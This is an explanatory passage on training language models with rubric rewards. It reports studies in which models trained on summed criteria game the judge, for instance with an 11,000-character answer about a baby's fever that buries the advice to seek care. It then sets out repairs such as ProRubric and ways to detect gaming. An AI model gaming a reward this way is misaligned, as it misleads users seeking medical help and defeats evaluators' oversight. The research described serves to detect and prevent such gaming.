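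The problem remained with the better judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues note that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

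*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding up the criteria. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate, physician-written criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right. A language model graded both.

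| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The model trained on the sum responded to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. The incentive was visible before training, since naming a relevant item in an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

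The proposed repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group adds to the reward only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, each met 90% of the time, and a hard one met 10% of the time, each independently of the others. Under a sum with equal weights, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the average reward. Under the group rule, the average reward is $0.9\times0.9\times0.1=0.081$. Raising an easy criterion to 100% adds only 0.009, while raising the hard one to 20% adds 0.081.

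ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. The model remained well below its starting point because the reward still adds up the groups' scores, so extra material can still earn credit. After training, its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. The grouping may not be necessary in medicine, where asking the judge for one overall score from the original list worked equally well. In science, though, regrouping and rewriting the criteria recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

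The paper's result is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, although the paper presents it as an alternative. Changing only how the criteria combine recovered less than 40% of the loss, so missing criteria could explain the rest. The effect also depends on the subject. Training on summed criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, for reasons that remain unclear.

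A simpler method, training the same model to imitate sample answers published with the rubrics, did better on the physicians' criteria. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. But it lowered scores by about 5 points on separate tests of medical and scientific knowledge, so it isn't clearly better overall. A developer with good examples should still probably try imitation before building a reward.

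Other repairs aim to catch gaming early. *Rubric Dropout* trains on one random part of the rubric at a time and has a stronger judge regrade answers every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues check for gaming without a second judge by letting the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measuring how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, while the training reward kept climbing.

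### What to share and what to specialise

The best argument for a shared objective is that its data come from many tasks and people, so it can penalise faults that one rubric's writer never thought of. Pooling also makes better use of scarce feedback, and each additional objective brings new errors for a model to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers have tested each defence against exploitable errors on only one task or a few models, so a developer with fifty rubrics can't assume that a safeguard for one protects the others.

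A shared objective can't satisfy people who want different things, however much data it is learned from. It tends to favour the majority, as happened when the chatbot learned to leave out grants for poorer students.

These arguments support using one general judge across tasks and giving it each user's or task's criteria, which it could apply alongside its broad knowledge of safety and accuracy. The near-perfect scores with users' own criteria suggest that this can work. Learned rubrics did worse on safety, which suggests that specific criteria should supplement the judge's general standards, not replace them. Where answers can be checked against a key, a program can replace the judge, provided someone has looked for ways to trick the program.

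If a developer adds a personal score to a safety score, a dangerous answer can still score well by being as short and friendly as the user likes. Requiring a minimum safety score before the personal score counts would prevent this. A user who likes brief answers would then get a brief instruction to call an ambulance. A model could still exploit errors in the safety judge, however.
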